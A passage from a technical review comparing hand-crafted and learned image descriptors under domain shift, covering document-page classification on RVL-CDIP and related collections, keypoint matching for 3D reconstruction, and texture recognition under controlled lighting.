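| Descriptor | NIST | MARG | CLEF-IP | IH1 | IH2 | IH3 |
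|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run lengths | 100 | 34.3 | 34.8 | 63.7 | 66.5 | 57.8 |
| Fisher vector, whole page | 99.8 | 38.2 | 43.4 | 75.6 | 64.9 | 64.0 |
| Fisher vectors on a 4 × 4 grid | 100 | 36.3 | 44.2 | 77.4 | 68.1 | 67.7 |
| Fisher vector, whole page, shortened by PCA | 99.9 | 38.2 | 50.9 | 79.1 | 70.6 | 68.3 |
| Hybrid on the 4 × 4 grid | 99.7 | 32.1 | 44.0 | 76.4 | 66.3 | 65.7 |
| AlexNet, last pooling layer | 100 | 38.7 | 40.9 | 75.1 | 78.8 | 67.7 |
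| GoogLeNet, block 4a | 100 | 36.4 | 42.4 | 78.5 | 81.8 | 73.4 |
| GoogLeNet, block 4e | 100 | 36.2 | 43.9 | 78.0 | 80.3 | 73.8 |

Fisher vectors lead the best network by 7 points on CLEF-IP (50.9 against 43.9) and by 0.6 points on IH1. The networks lead by 11.2 points on IH2, 5.5 on IH3 and 0.5 on MARG.

Csurka and colleagues claim in their abstract that under a large shift Fisher vectors "generalize better and often obtain the best results". They tested retrieval, clustering and a classifier that assigns each image to the class with the nearest average vector, which makes 18 comparisons across the six collections. Fisher vectors won four outright (all three tasks on CLEF-IP, and retrieval on IH1), and networks won nine. Of the other five, the three on NIST were ties at 100, the hybrid won clustering on MARG, and a hybrid tied with GoogLeNet for classification on IH1.

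The evidence for the abstract's claim therefore comes almost entirely from the patent figures. These differ most from the source, but they are a single collection, so the three tasks that use them are not independent tests. The paper concludes more cautiously that the best descriptor depends on the target collection.

Layout explains part of the pattern, because a whole-page Fisher vector almost ignores where on the page a shape appears. This helps with patents, where a flowchart box means the same thing anywhere, but hurts on IH2, where one category is a page with a table at the top and another at the bottom. On IH2, even run lengths beat the whole-page Fisher vector before PCA, probably because they describe each region separately.

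### How much of the patent result is due to the descriptor

Csurka and colleagues improved the winning Fisher vector with a step they didn't apply to the network features. They used a second PCA to shorten it from 40,960 numbers to 4,096, which raised its retrieval score on CLEF-IP from 43.4 to 50.9. Without this step, the best Fisher vector would have led the best network on CLEF-IP by less than one point in each of the three tasks, and GoogLeNet would have had the best retrieval score on IH1.

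The gain may come from subtracting the average vector, which is normally the first step of PCA. Two images with the vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.8, because both contain the same 3. Subtracting their average, (3, 0), changes the similarity to −1. The same step might have helped the network features, whose similarity is never below zero because they contain no negative numbers.

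The descriptors also received images of different sizes and proportions. The networks took inputs of 224 by 224 pixels, whatever the shape of the original. The Fisher vectors used up to 250,000 pixels, about five times as many, and kept the original proportions. Some patent figures are more than ten times as long as they are wide. Squeezing a drawing 2,000 pixels wide and 200 pixels tall into a square turns a circle into an ellipse ten times as tall as it is wide. Csurka and colleagues mention this as a possible cause of the networks' lower scores. It is a fault in how they prepared the images, so it is weak evidence about learned features in general.

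The Fisher vectors gave very similar results in preliminary experiments when Csurka and colleagues fitted the local PCA and the mixture to each target collection instead of RVL-CDIP, so fitting them to RVL-CDIP probably did little harm. Run lengths, the only descriptor with nothing fitted, scored lowest on CLEF-IP, IH1 and IH3, so avoiding fitting to the source data was not enough to make a descriptor transfer well.

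### Loss of transfer in the upper layers

The choice of layer mattered more than the choice between Fisher vectors and networks. The table above shows the networks' best layers, which Csurka and colleagues chose by retrieval score on the target collections. The layers nearest the output did much worse.

| Layer | Numbers per image | NIST | CLEF-IP | IH3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, last pooling layer | 9,216 | 100 | 40.9 | 67.7 |
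| AlexNet, first fully connected layer | 4,096 | 99.9 | 38.6 | 63.6 |
| AlexNet, second fully connected layer | 4,096 | 93.6 | 28.9 | 43.8 |
| GoogLeNet, block 4e | 163,072 | 100 | 43.9 | 73.8 |
| GoogLeNet, block 5b | 50,176 | 99.9 | 39.0 | 67.9 |
| GoogLeNet, final average | 1,024 | 78.9 | 32.2 | 44.7 |

AlexNet's last hidden layer scored 28.9 on CLEF-IP, 12 points below its last pooling layer. On the tax forms, GoogLeNet's final features scored 78.9, while counting runs of black and white pixels gave a perfect score.

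Csurka and colleagues suggest that training on only 16 classes may be responsible. Training rewards a network only for separating those classes. Two different tax forms both count as "form" in RVL-CDIP, so the upper layers can give them nearly the same vector without increasing the training error. If they do, the vectors lack the detail needed to tell the two forms apart in a collection that treats them as separate categories.

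This fits AlexNet's two fully connected layers. Both have 4,096 numbers, so the fall from 38.6 to 28.9 on CLEF-IP can't be due to a shorter vector. It fits GoogLeNet's last step less well. Block 5b outputs a 7 by 7 grid with 1,024 numbers at each position, and the final features are the average over those 49 positions. Averaging has no weights to train, so the fall from 67.9 to 44.7 on IH3 comes from discarding position.

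The hybrid is a partial check because it receives the same Fisher vectors as the SVM. Training layers on top of the 4 × 4 version added 4.2 points on RVL-CDIP. It lowered retrieval scores on all six other collections but improved clustering on four of them. The comparison doesn't include a direct test, which would train the same network on the same pages with more categories.

### New documents in the old categories

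We can measure how much accuracy a trained classifier loses on new pages only if those pages belong to the categories it was trained on. Larson, Lim and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Performance on Document Image Classifiers*, collected 1,002 such pages, called RVL-CDIP-N, from web searches and a public archive of government and legal documents. The pages cover 12 of the 16 categories. Most are digital files that were never on paper, and few concern tobacco.

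AlexNet's accuracy fell from 88.5% on RVL-CDIP to 56.7% on the new pages, and GoogLeNet's fell from 87.1% to 60.2%. The accuracy of DiT, a vision transformer pretrained on scanned documents, fell from 93.3% to 78.6%. Larson and colleagues suspected that the classifiers had come to depend on scanner noise, so they added artificial noise to the new pages. Accuracy changed by less than two points for five of the six models and dropped by eight points for DiT, so missing noise was not the cause.

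*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) found a larger cause in the source collection. Reviewers checked all 400,000 pages and judged about 10.5% of the labels wrong, with error rates from 1.5% for resumes to 31.3% for letters. Larson and Leach then corrected the labels where they could, removed the other faulty pages, and retrained the models. The table gives accuracy in percent. Its last four rows show results for linear SVMs, three trained on frozen image features and one on word counts.

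| Model | RVL-CDIP, original labels | RVL-CDIP-N, original labels | RVL-CDIP, corrected labels | RVL-CDIP-N, corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 89.3 | 61.4 | 92.8 | 73.1 |
| GoogLeNet | 89.2 | 64.0 | 93.2 | 76.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 90.9 | 66.6 | 94.3 | 78.1 |
| DiT | 92.8 | 71.2 | 95.9 | 86.9 |
| Frozen ImageNet ResNet-50 | 76.9 | 56.0 | 82.3 | 62.1 |
| Frozen CLIP | 87.5 | 81.1 | 93.8 | 88.3 |
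| Frozen SigLIP | 90.7 | 87.7 | 95.6 | 95.6 |
| Word counts | 88.9 | 84.6 | 93.4 | 85.7 |

Correcting the training labels raised AlexNet's accuracy on the new pages by 11.7 points and cut the gap between its accuracy on the original test pages and on the new pages from 27.9 to 19.7 points. The original test pages had hidden most of the harm from the label errors because they contain the same kinds of error as the training pages. A network that has learned to label certain memos as letters is marked correct for this on RVL-CDIP but wrong elsewhere, so part of the accuracy loss on the new pages was due to concept shift.

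The remaining gap probably understates the effect of the change in images, because the new pages are easier to classify. Larson and colleagues included only clear-cut examples. Four networks that match images to category names, with no training on RVL-CDIP, scored 36 to 41 points higher on the new pages than on the old ones. Some of that difference comes from wrong labels in RVL-CDIP and from category names that describe its contents poorly.

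The accuracies that Csurka and colleagues reported on the source collection in 2016 were probably too high. The audit found that about 35% of the RVL-CDIP test pages have a near-duplicate among the training pages, and removing these duplicates lowers AlexNet's accuracy from 89.3% to 85.8%. The uncorrected labels, along with the small number of classes, may also have harmed the upper layers of the 2016 networks.

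### Stamped codes

RVL-CDIP has an unusually clear dataset signature. During the lawsuits, the parties stamped an identification code on nearly every page, and related documents often received neighbouring numbers. A classifier given only the position, format and text of these codes chose the correct category out of 16 for 69.2% of the test pages. For example, almost all codes on handwritten pages begin with a 5.

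The image networks used this shortcut, losing between 3.1 and 4.8 points when Larson and Leach blanked out the codes on the test pages. Yet removing the codes from the training pages didn't help on RVL-CDIP-N, where AlexNet fell from 61.4% to 59.9% and GoogLeNet from 64.0% to 61.7%. A likely reason is that the new pages have no codes at all, so codes could not mislead the networks there. In the experiments of Stojnić and colleagues, by contrast, the mismatched JPEG settings pointed towards a wrong class.

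### Frozen features on the new documents

The frozen features in the table differ widely. SigLIP, which learned to match web images with their captions as CLIP did, lost only 3.0 points with the original labels and nothing with the corrected ones. On the new pages it beat every fine-tuned image network, although only the linear classifier on top had been trained on RVL-CDIP. The frozen ResNet-50, which had learned 1,000 classes from ImageNet photographs, did worse than the same network fine-tuned on documents. Having more training classes evidently isn't enough when the training images look nothing like documents. SigLIP may also have seen pages similar to those in RVL-CDIP-N, or even some of the same pages, because that collection comes from the public web.

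None of these later studies tested Fisher vectors or run lengths, as the 2016 comparison did. Their closest equivalent to a hand-crafted descriptor is a word count that weights each word by how rare it is. It lost 4.3 points with the original labels, but its accuracy depends on the software that reads the page. Replacing the commercial text reader with the free program Tesseract lowered its accuracy on RVL-CDIP from 88.9% to 79.8%.

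The training method may also affect transfer. *Rule-Based Reinforcement Learning for Document Image Classification with Vision Language Models* (2025) compares two ways of training an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,600 RVL-CDIP pages. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce the labels, worked better on RVL-CDIP. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own answers when they pass fixed checks, worked slightly better on RVL-CDIP-N, though this result comes from a single model.

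### Whether confidence gives a warning

A classifier that fails on unfamiliar documents would do less damage if its confidence also fell. Larson and Leach tested whether it does, using 2,915 pages that belong to none of the 16 categories, such as sheet music and court filings. They measured how often a page from one of the categories gets higher confidence than a page from outside them. Random confidence scores would give 50%.

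AlexNet ranked 87.7% of such pairs correctly when the pages that belong came from the RVL-CDIP test set. When they came from RVL-CDIP-N, it ranked only 64.3% correctly, or 73.1% after training on corrected labels. Larson and Leach infer that the image networks are confident about pages that look like old scans, whatever their category. The score for BERT, a language model that reads only the text, barely changed, from 83.8% to 81.4%.

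## Matching points between photographs of one scene

To work out where two photographers stood in front of the same building, a program has to find the same physical points in both pictures. This takes hundreds of local descriptors per picture, whereas sorting documents takes one vector per page. The program compares the descriptors directly by their distance, without a classifier. A network trained on one set of scenes therefore has to give matching patches descriptors that are close together on every other set too.

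### From keypoints to camera positions

Jin, Mishkin and colleagues, in a benchmark of the whole process, follow a sequence that has changed little since SIFT.

1. A detector picks keypoints in each photograph, and a descriptor turns the patch around each keypoint into a vector.
2. For each vector in one photograph, the program finds the closest vector in the other. It usually drops the match if the second-closest vector is almost as close, as happens on a facade with identical windows. This filter is the ratio test.
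3. A procedure called RANSAC draws a few matches at random, computes the camera geometry they imply, and counts how many other matches agree with it. After many draws, it keeps the geometry with the most support.
4. With more than two photographs, a structure-from-motion program combines the matches into a 3D model, adjusting camera positions and 3D points together until they fit the keypoints as closely as possible.

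The share of correct matches has a large effect on step 3. One common version of RANSAC draws seven matches at a time. If half the matches are correct, 1 in 128 draws (0.5⁷) contains only correct ones. If 10% are correct, only 1 in 10 million does. Jin, Mishkin and colleagues note in *Image Matching Across Wide Baselines* (2020) that the share can fall below 10% when the viewpoints are far apart. But once a pair of photographs has plenty of correct matches, more of them barely change the estimated camera position.

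### Training a patch descriptor

The training patches usually come from 3D models built from photographs. Two patches form a matching pair if they show the same 3D point and a non-matching pair otherwise. The program that builds the model typically relies on SIFT, but a network can still learn matches that SIFT misses. Schönberger, Hardmeier and colleagues (2017) explain why in *Comparative Evaluation of Hand-Crafted and Learned Local Features*. If SIFT matches patch A to patch B and patch B to patch C, all three belong to one 3D point, so A and C become a training pair even if SIFT could not match them.

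Many networks train on triplets, which consist of a patch a, a matching patch p and a non-matching patch n. With d for the distance between two descriptors and m for a fixed margin, the triplet loss is

max(0, m + d(a, p) − d(a, n)).

With a margin of 1, a matching distance of 0.6 and a non-matching distance of 1.1, the loss is 1 + 0.6 − 1.1 = 0.5. Training then changes the weights to pull a and p together and push a and n apart. If the non-matching distance is 1.8, the loss is zero and the triplet does not change the weights.

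Most randomly chosen non-matching patches soon reach that point because they look very different, so researchers search for difficult ones. HardNet, a network introduced in *Working hard to know your neighbor's margins* (2017), does this within each batch of training pairs. *A Large Dataset for Improving Patch Matching* (Mitra, Doiphode and colleagues, 2018) describes the calculation. The program computes the distance from the first patch of each pair to the second patch of every pair, which gives a square table with the matching pairs on the diagonal. For each matching pair, it finds the closest non-matching patch to either member and uses that distance in the triplet loss.

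For years most of these networks were trained on the same collection of image patches from the Statue of Liberty, Notre-Dame and Yosemite. Three places are a narrow source for a descriptor that people may use on any scene. Each place has more than 400,000 patches, all cut out around keypoints from SIFT's detector. Mitra and colleagues also found pairs in the collection that were wrongly labelled as matching.

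### The first comparison with SIFT

Fischer, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2014), in *Descriptor Matching with Convolutional Neural Networks*, noted that nobody had yet studied how well convolutional networks perform at matching, and they did not expect good results. Training a network to name objects may make it less sensitive to the small differences that distinguish one window from the next.

One study compared two networks with SIFT. The first was trained to classify ImageNet images. The second learned without labels from 16,000 patches of Flickr photographs, with each patch altered in 150 random ways and treated as its own class. The test used 400 image pairs, made by applying six kinds of change to 16 other Flickr photographs. Both networks clearly beat SIFT on rotation, zoom, perspective, lighting and non-linear distortion, by about as much as SIFT beat raw pixels. On blur, the ImageNet network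 lost to SIFT, but the second network, whose training included blur, narrowly beat it.

This test contains little domain shift for the network trained without labels. That network's training patches also came from Flickr, and Fischer and colleagues had altered them by rotation, scaling, contrast changes and blur, much as they altered the test images. They also used the test images to choose the patch size for every method. Results on an older set of 48 real photographs give some independent support. Both networks beat SIFT on average, but SIFT beat the ImageNet network under blur and compression.

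### Why the winner depends on the task

*HPatches* (Balntas, Lenc and colleagues, 2017) is a larger test built from real photographs. It has 116 sequences of six images, 57 with changes of light and 59 with changes of viewpoint. The scenes are flat or nearly flat, so one can compute exactly where each point in one image lies in another. Balntas and colleagues detected keypoints in one image of each sequence, projected them into the other five, and cut out the patches. They then shifted, rotated and stretched the patches slightly to imitate the errors of a real detector. Every descriptor was tested on the same patches, so differences in detectors could not affect the results.

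The study compared SIFT and RootSIFT with several networks trained on the three-place collection. RootSIFT rescales a SIFT vector so that its entries add up to 1, then takes the square root of each entry, which reduces the influence of the largest ones. The study also tested most descriptors with post-processing, which it calls whitening and normalisation.

| Task | What the program has to do | Leading descriptors, all post-processed |
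|---|---|---|
| Verification | Decide whether two patches match | The networks TFeat and DeepCompare |
| Matching | Find a patch's counterpart among all patches of another image | RootSIFT and the network DeepDesc |
| Retrieval | Find five counterparts among 20,000 other patches | RootSIFT and DeepDesc |

Balntas and colleagues rank RootSIFT first for matching in one paragraph and second in another. The margin was small either way, and the gap between SIFT and the networks was much narrower than in verification.

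Part of the explanation is that training on matching and non-matching pairs is almost the same task as verification, and matching is much harder. Suppose a descriptor places a patch closer to its true counterpart than to a random wrong patch 99% of the time. That is excellent for verification, which judges single pairs, but matching in an image with 1,000 patches requires the true counterpart to be closer than all 999 others. If these comparisons were independent, this would happen with probability 0.99⁹⁹⁹, or about 1 in 23,000. At 99.9% per comparison, the probability rises to 37%. Successful matching therefore depends on the few wrong patches that look most similar, which random training pairs rarely include.

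For example, the same test included a deliberately crude descriptor made up of two numbers, the mean and standard deviation of the patch's brightness. It scored well at verification, because two random patches often differ in brightness, but it failed completely at matching and retrieval.

Later experiments with HardNet fit the same explanation. *Working hard to know your neighbor's margins* reports that TFeat's performance fell quickly as more non-matching patches were added to the search. Training TFeat's network with HardNet's loss, which concentrates on the closest non-matching patches, improved matching and retrieval but left verification about the same. The weakness therefore came from how TFeat was trained rather than from the design of its network.

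### What whitening does to SIFT

Whitening, which is also the first step of CORAL, rescales descriptors so that they vary equally in all directions. Suppose a descriptor has two uncorrelated numbers, with standard deviations of 10 and 1. The correct counterpart of a patch differs from it by 4 in the first number and 0.2 in the second, and a wrong patch differs by 1 and 3. The distances are 4.0 and 3.2, so the program picks the wrong patch. Dividing each number by its standard deviation changes the differences to (0.4, 0.2) and (0.1, 3). The distances are then 0.45 and 3.0, so the program picks the correct patch.

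SIFT does not balance its 128 numbers in this way. Neighbouring histogram cells often rise and fall together, so a few common patterns can dominate the distance. A network trained with a distance-based loss has already adjusted its output to that distance, so post-processing should help it less. Post-processing did help SIFT considerably and TFeat only a little, but it also helped DeepCompare a lot, so the explanation doesn't hold for every network.

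Whitening is also fitted to data. Balntas and colleagues computed it from part of their dataset and tuned one of its settings separately for each descriptor to maximise performance on part of the dataset. They did the same for the networks, so the comparison between descriptors is fair. But the winning version of RootSIFT combined a hand-crafted formula with an adaptation to the target images, so its rank doesn't show how well the formula alone works on unfamiliar data.

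Even with whitening, SIFT's scores fell more than those of some networks when the patches were badly misaligned, especially at verification. Networks can learn from examples to tolerate misalignment, while the size of SIFT's cells limits how much it can tolerate.

Training on more varied scenes helped learned descriptors on HPatches. Mitra and colleagues collected photographs of 30 scenes and trained HardNet's network on 25 of them, using the same loss. Compared with the version trained on the three-place collection, results improved by 8% for matching, 4% for verification and 10% for retrieval.

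### Building 3D models

Most applications need camera positions and 3D models, which a better matching score does not guarantee. Schönberger and colleagues therefore tested both matching and 3D reconstruction. They compared four learned descriptors with RootSIFT and two improved versions of it. RootSIFT-PCA shortens the vector to 80 numbers, and DSP-SIFT collects gradients from several patch sizes around each keypoint instead of one. All descriptors used SIFT's keypoints except LIFT, a network with its own detector.

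Recall is the share of all true matches that the program found, and precision is the share of its proposed matches that were right. The table shows both in percent.

| Descriptor | Exposure: recall | JPEG: recall | Scale: recall | Rotation: recall | Day and night: recall | Day and night: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RootSIFT | 79.0 | 37.9 | 22.4 | 20.8 | 25.6 | 93.8 |
| RootSIFT-PCA | 81.0 | 51.6 | 84.0 | 28.5 | 29.2 | 80.4 |
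| DSP-SIFT | 84.1 | 62.8 | 73.9 | 28.1 | 26.2 | 77.8 |
| ConvOpt (learned) | 76.5 | 46.6 | 76.1 | 16.1 | 28.9 | 73.9 |
| DeepDesc (learned) | 18.2 | 41.0 | 71.9 | 19.1 | 8.4 | 37.8 |
| TFeat (learned) | 73.1 | 39.2 | 68.9 | 14.1 | 22.9 | 76.5 |
| LIFT (learned) | 64.0 | 51.5 | 98.4 | 2.3 | 19.3 | 71.2 |

Schönberger and colleagues report recall for eight kinds of change. Across these, a learned descriptor had higher recall than RootSIFT in 18 of 32 comparisons. But the better of the two improved SIFT versions had higher recall than every learned descriptor for every kind of change except scale.

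Between day and night photographs, RootSIFT found about a quarter of the true matches, and 94% of its proposed matches were correct. ConvOpt found slightly more true matches, but with lower precision. DeepDesc found only 8%, and most of its proposed matches were wrong. DeepDesc also did badly when only the exposure changed, a change that SIFT's normalisation largely cancels. TFeat, another network trained on the three places, performed nearly as well as RootSIFT under exposure changes, so this weakness is specific to DeepDesc rather than common to learned descriptors.

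LIFT learned from internet photographs, which are mostly upright, so it found only 2.3% of the true matches when the images were rotated. SIFT measures each patch relative to the patch's own orientation, so it does not need rotated training examples.

The next table shows how many photographs a structure-from-motion program could place in a 3D model with each descriptor. The photographs of the first five landmarks come from Flickr. Those of Cornell University's campus span different seasons and times of day.

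| Scene (photographs) | RootSIFT | RootSIFT-PCA | DSP-SIFT | ConvOpt | DeepDesc | TFeat | LIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madrid Metropolis (1,344) | 440 | 465 | 476 | 455 | 377 | 439 | 430 |
| Gendarmenmarkt (1,463) | 950 | 953 | 975 | 945 | 809 | 953 | 942 |
| Tower of London (1,576) | 702 | 692 | 755 | 719 | 551 | 714 | 715 |
| Alamo (2,915) | 743 | 746 | 754 | 703 | 665 | 683 | 768 |
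| Roman Forum (2,364) | 1,407 | 1,463 | 1,583 | 1,376 | 1,173 | 1,450 | 1,434 |
| Cornell (6,514) | 4,999 | 3,049 | 4,946 | 1,986 | 3,489 | 5,428 | 3,798 |

The learned descriptors mostly lost their advantage over plain RootSIFT. They placed more photographs than RootSIFT in only 9 of 24 comparisons, and Schönberger and colleagues describe the learned descriptors and RootSIFT as typically on par. DSP-SIFT placed the most photographs in four of the six scenes. LIFT placed fewer photographs of the Roman Forum than DSP-SIFT or TFeat did, although its training data came from a model of that scene.

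On three easier scenes, every descriptor placed every photograph. For one of them, a fountain, DSP-SIFT produced 129,000 correct matches and RootSIFT 76,000, yet both gave camera positions with an average error of 2 millimetres.

The results vary most for Cornell, where TFeat placed 5,428 photographs and ConvOpt 1,986. The hand-crafted RootSIFT-PCA did almost as badly as ConvOpt. Part of this variation may come from how the program chose which photographs to match. For Cornell, the Alamo and the Roman Forum, it matched each photograph only with the 100 most similar ones found by a bag-of-visual-words search, whose vocabulary Schönberger and colleagues had fitted to photographs of Oxford. A descriptor could therefore fail because this search selected the wrong pairs.

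Schönberger and colleagues also left out the ratio test for all descriptors, because in preliminary experiments it worked only for SIFT. This made the procedure uniform, but it meant that RootSIFT was tested without a filter its users normally apply.

### How much depends on tuning

Such choices can change which descriptor performs best, so Jin and colleagues tuned each method separately on two landmarks and then compared the methods on nine others. They took their reference camera positions from models built with all available photographs of a landmark, up to several thousand. They then tested how well each method recovered those positions from two photographs, or from groups of 5 to 25.

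Their score is higher when errors are smaller. For each pair of photographs, they took the larger of the angular errors in the camera's rotation and its direction of movement. They then averaged the shares of pairs with an error below 1°, below 2° and so on up to 10°. A pair with an error of 3.5° counts as correct at seven of the ten thresholds and so contributes 0.7.

SIFT scored 36.4 out of 100 on the tuning landmarks, 29% below its tuned score, when RANSAC used the default settings recommended by the software library OpenCV. The best threshold for the ratio test also differed between descriptors, and Jin and colleagues warn that one could pick a threshold to favour a particular method. The table gives tuned scores out of 100, with up to 8,000 or 2,000 keypoints per photograph.

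| Method | Two photographs, 8,000 keypoints | Two photographs, 2,000 keypoints | Groups, 8,000 keypoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIFT | 45.8 | 28.8 | 62.6 |
| RootSIFT | 49.3 | 31.5 | 67.7 |
| SIFT keypoints with HardNet | 55.4 | 40.3 | 71.0 |
| SIFT keypoints with SOSNet | 55.9 | 39.8 | 70.2 |
| Learned keypoints (Key.Net) with HardNet | 49.9 | 41.4 | 64.8 |
| R2D2 (learned as a whole) | 44.4 | 36.1 | 68.3 |
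| D2-Net (learned as a whole) | 25.1 | 18.1 | 47.5 |

With 8,000 keypoints and two photographs, the best network scored 13% higher than RootSIFT. On the three-place patches, published methods had improved on SIFT by up to a factor of 39. Jin and colleagues suspected that the networks had overfitted to those patches. For SIFT, the wrong RANSAC settings lowered the score more than the wrong descriptor did, although the two effects were measured on different landmarks.

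With 8,000 keypoints, the best methods combined SIFT's hand-crafted detector with a learned descriptor. D2-Net, which learned both parts together, scored about half as high as RootSIFT, despite excellent results on other benchmarks. Jin and colleagues think its keypoints may be too imprecise because it locates them on a shrunken image. With only 2,000 keypoints, the quality of each one matters more, and Key.Net's learned keypoints did best. RootSIFT was 24% behind the best method.

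More varied training data didn't help here. A version of HardNet trained on three datasets scored 53.9 with two photographs, compared with 55.4 for the original, which was trained only on images of the Statue of Liberty. This conflicts with what Mitra and colleagues found on HPatches, but the datasets and tests were different, so the two results don't show how much variety helps.

The effect of a learned filter for removing wrong matches depended strongly on the descriptor. Jin and colleagues trained the filter on SIFT matches from two landmarks. On new landmarks, with one version of RANSAC, it raised SIFT's score by 4% and SURF's by 18%, but lowered HardNet's by 7%, R2D2's by 29% and D2-Net's by up to 45%. The photographs were the same for every descriptor, but the descriptors made different kinds of errors from those the filter had learned.

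The landmarks in this benchmark resemble the places the networks were trained on, so the results are weak evidence of how the networks would perform on unfamiliar kinds of scenes. Jin and colleagues also rotated sideways photographs upright, which removed the kind of change that had made LIFT fail.

### Matchers on unfamiliar kinds of scenes

Newer learned systems often output the matches themselves, not just descriptions of patches. SuperGlue, LoFTR and DKM, for example, are networks that process both photographs together. Developers usually train separate versions, one on indoor scans and one on photographs of outdoor landmarks. *GIM* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2024) tested these networks on twelve datasets that none of them had trained on, eight real and four simulated, with about 3,800 image pairs from each.

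The table uses a score similar to that of Jin and colleagues, but with a limit of 5°. It includes the outdoor versions of SuperGlue and LoFTR, and the version of DKM trained on both indoor and outdoor images.

| Test images | RootSIFT | SuperGlue | LoFTR | DKM | DKM with GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aerial and wild scenes (GL3D) | 43.5 | 29.7 | 29.3 | 44.4 | 58.3 |
| Objects (BlendedMVS) | 33.6 | 24.2 | 22.5 | 37.0 | 47.8 |
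| Driving (KITTI) | 35.2 | 28.0 | 36.1 | 40.2 | 42.1 |
| School and park (ETH3D) | 48.7 | 59.3 | 60.1 | 73.3 | 74.5 |
| Driving, changing sunlight (RobotCar) | 14.7 | 20.9 | 19.4 | 23.1 | 25.1 |
| Simulated aerial and wild scenes (GTA-SfM) | 43.9 | 29.3 | 30.3 | 55.7 | 60.6 |
| Mean of all twelve datasets | 32.6 | 31.2 | 33.1 | 46.2 | 49.4 |

(For RootSIFT, the paper prints a mean of 31.8, but its twelve scores average 32.6.)

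RootSIFT beat SuperGlue on five of the twelve datasets and LoFTR on three. Its largest leads were on the aerial and wild scenes, which look least like photographs of landmarks. It did worse than both SuperGlue and LoFTR when the weather, season or sunlight changed. DKM beat RootSIFT on all twelve datasets.

The choice of training images could matter more than the choice between SIFT and a network. The indoor version of LoFTR averaged 10.7 on the twelve datasets, a third of the outdoor version's score. On landmark photographs like the outdoor version's training images, the indoor version scored 4.0 and the outdoor version 52.8.

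GIM is a training method that widens the range of training data. It applies a matcher trained in the usual way to 50 hours of tourist videos from 26 countries. Frames 20, 40 or 80 apart still look similar, so the matcher finds many correct matches between them, and a robust fitting step removes most of the wrong ones. GIM then chains the matches. If a point in frame 1 matches one in frame 41, and that point matches one in frame 81, the first and last points become a training match. Repeating this links frames that look too different for the original matcher to match directly. SIFT-based models supply pairs that SIFT missed in the same way.

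Training on these matches raised DKM's average from 46.2 to 49.4, and 100 hours of video raised it to 51.2. LoFTR gained more, from 33.1 to 39.1, and then beat RootSIFT on all twelve datasets. SuperGlue rose to 34.3 but remained behind RootSIFT on four of them, including both sets of aerial and wild scenes.

In this test, SIFT still beat some learned matchers on unfamiliar scenes, but it no longer beat the best one. Its matches were also good enough to train a learned matcher. When Shen and colleagues labelled the videos with RootSIFT alone, DKM reached 49.3, almost the same as with the full set of labelling methods. The twelve datasets contain no underwater, thermal or medical images, so DKM's lead over RootSIFT may not extend to those.

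## Changing only the light, the noise or the surface texture

Photographs of one landmark can differ in viewpoint, camera, season and weather at once, so it is hard to tell which change made a match fail. In a laboratory, researchers can keep the object and camera fixed and change a single factor. Cusano, Napoletano and Schettini (2015) did this with food in *Evaluating color texture descriptors under large variations of controlled lighting conditions*.

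### Sixty-eight foods under 46 lights

In one study, researchers placed 68 foods, such as rice, salt and flour, under a fixed camera in a dark room and lit them with two computer monitors. They varied the brightness, colour and direction of the light by changing what the monitors displayed. They took 46 pictures of each food, cut every picture into 16 squares, and used eight squares for training and eight for testing. The classifier gave each test square the label of the training square whose descriptor was nearest to its own.

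In the first column of the table, the training and test squares were photographed under the same light. In the other columns, the training squares were all photographed under one light and the test squares under another. The portion of food is the same throughout, so any further loss of accuracy is due to the light. The figures are percentages of squares classified correctly, averaged over all pairs of lights.

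| Descriptor | Same light | Brightness | Direction | Daylight colour | LED colour | Colour and direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour histogram | 94.9 | 15.9 | 40.8 | 56.5 | 37.5 | 10.2 |
| Colour histogram, normalised | 97.2 | 67.1 | 64.1 | 37.4 | 17.4 | 12.6 |
| Local binary patterns, grey | 80.4 | 51.2 | 47.1 | 77.8 | 70.8 | 18.7 |
| SIFT words, grey | 89.7 | 87.4 | 67.4 | 90.0 | 88.9 | 39.3 |
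| Fisher vector on SIFT, grey | 85.6 | 81.0 | 69.3 | 86.6 | 84.6 | 46.0 |
| AlexNet | 94.9 | 85.0 | 80.3 | 95.8 | 88.6 | 39.4 |
| VGG-16 | 98.2 | 94.1 | 91.2 | 97.4 | 93.7 | 63.6 |

The colour histogram sorts pixels into bins by their red, green and blue values and counts the pixels in each bin. Under a dimmer light nearly every pixel moves to a different bin, and accuracy falls from 94.9% to 15.9%. The normalised version first divides each of a pixel's three values by their sum. A pixel of (60, 90, 150) becomes (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), and so does the same pixel at half the brightness, (30, 45, 75). This prevents much of the damage from changes in brightness but doesn't correct for changes in the light's colour. If a warmer light raises red by half, the pixel is (90, 90, 150) and becomes (0.27, 0.27, 0.45). With LED lights of different colours, the normalised histogram was right only 17.4% of the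 time, less often than the plain one.

A local binary pattern (LBP) records which pixels in a ring around a point are at least as bright as the point, and the descriptor counts how often each pattern occurs. In theory it tolerates more brightness changes than SIFT, because its comparisons stay the same under any change that preserves the order of brightness, including the square root that altered SIFT's vector. Yet its accuracy fell from 80.4% to 51.2% when the brightness changed, which surprised Cusano and colleagues. Noise is a likely reason. Neighbouring pixels on a smooth surface are almost equal, so in a dim picture noise determines which of them is brighter. SIFT adds up the strengths of gradients, so tiny differences have little effect on it, and the accuracy of SIFT words fell by only about two percentage points.

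Changing the colour of the light also barely affected SIFT words. VGG-16, a 16-layer convolutional network trained on ImageNet, was better on average, but for the worst pair of LED colours it dropped to 77.6%, while SIFT words never went below 86.8%. The network did worst on fine-grained foods such as salt, flour and sugar. Cusano and colleagues attribute this to its training on pictures of objects, which have coarser detail.

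The networks did better than the hand-crafted descriptors when the direction of the light changed. A grain of rice lit from the left is bright on its left side. When the light moves to the right, the gradients across the grain reverse, and neither subtraction nor division can cancel the reversal. SIFT words averaged 67.4% and VGG-16 averaged 91.2%. For the worst pair of directions, SIFT words scored 16.2% and VGG-16 scored 66.7%.

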